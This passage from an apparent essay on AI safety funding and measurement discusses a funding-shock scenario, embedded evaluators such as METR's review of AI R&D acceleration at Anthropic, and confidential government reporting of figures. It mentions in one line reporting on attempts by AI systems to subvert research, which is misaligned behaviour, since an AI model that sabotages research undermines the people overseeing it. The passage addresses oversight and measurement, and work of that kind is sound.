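**The effects of a financial shock** are the least studied of the six. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) presents a scenario model of how much new philanthropic money could reach the field over the next decade and how much of it the field could use well. Safety organisations also need a model of a sharp fall in funding.

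Suppose a group gets 60 percent of its income from people who own AI shares, and they cut their giving in proportion when the shares lose 70 percent of their value. The group would lose 42 percent of its income. With a year's spending in reserve, it could continue unchanged for more than two years, but with two months' spending in reserve, it could do so for less than five months. A funder could collect these figures from its grant recipients in a few weeks. Learning how much companies would cut their own safety teams would be harder.

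### What embedded evaluators could supply

AI companies hold most of the missing data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, argues that companies are best placed to track how much AI automates AI research, and that outsiders' guesses from indirect signs would be far less reliable. But a company that is the only one to publish its data may help its rivals or attract regulation, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

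Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem, and Anthropic plans to have them monitor measures like those it published. The first results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined confidential evidence and could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the published version. It said the removals were aimed at information that could speed up other developers.

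That is a fair reason, since publishing how one company accelerated its research could increase the pace that researchers are trying to measure. But it also requires readers to trust METR's judgment. A second opinion would be more valuable because METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Evaluators from another organisation could review that evidence and, without revealing it, publish whether they agree with METR.

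Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They think this would suit figures on compute use and on attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Totals protect companies less well when only a few report. If there were two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly, whereas with five it would learn only the sum for the other four.

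Evaluators inside AI companies might learn how many hospitals use a model but not how many patients it harmed. They also may not see the terms of a data-centre loan, so researchers would still need agreements with hospitals, insurers and lenders.

### How to tell if a wider scope is failing

The clearest warning would be weaker technical research. Signs of this would be technical posts left empty because researchers had moved to policy, developers adopting fewer safety methods, and more findings that other groups can't reproduce. These are better measures than the balance of staff or the number of papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the non-technical share of the estimated headcount rose from 25 to 45 percent, but the number of technical staff doubled. Counting papers won't help much when AI can write them.

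Another warning sign would be studies that inform no decisions. Sarma and colleagues note that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how a choice would change the outcome. A legislator can do little with a forecast that some capability has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030, but an estimate of how much longer it would take under a 90-day waiting period than under a 60-day one would be more useful.

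Funders could ask applicants to name the decision their study is for, who will make it and what result would change it. Two years later, they could check whether the decision-maker used the study. They should make some allowance for measurements that have to be taken before anyone needs them, such as a record of how fast AI research was moving before a limit was imposed. But such a project has failed if a legislature votes on a limit and nobody consults the record.

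Funders should also worry if they approve studies that none of their reviewers can assess, if several groups publish the same estimate of data-centre spending, or if companies withdraw access after an unwelcome finding. Withdrawn access could mean that the research was good, so a funder would need to find out why the company withdrew it before cutting the grant.
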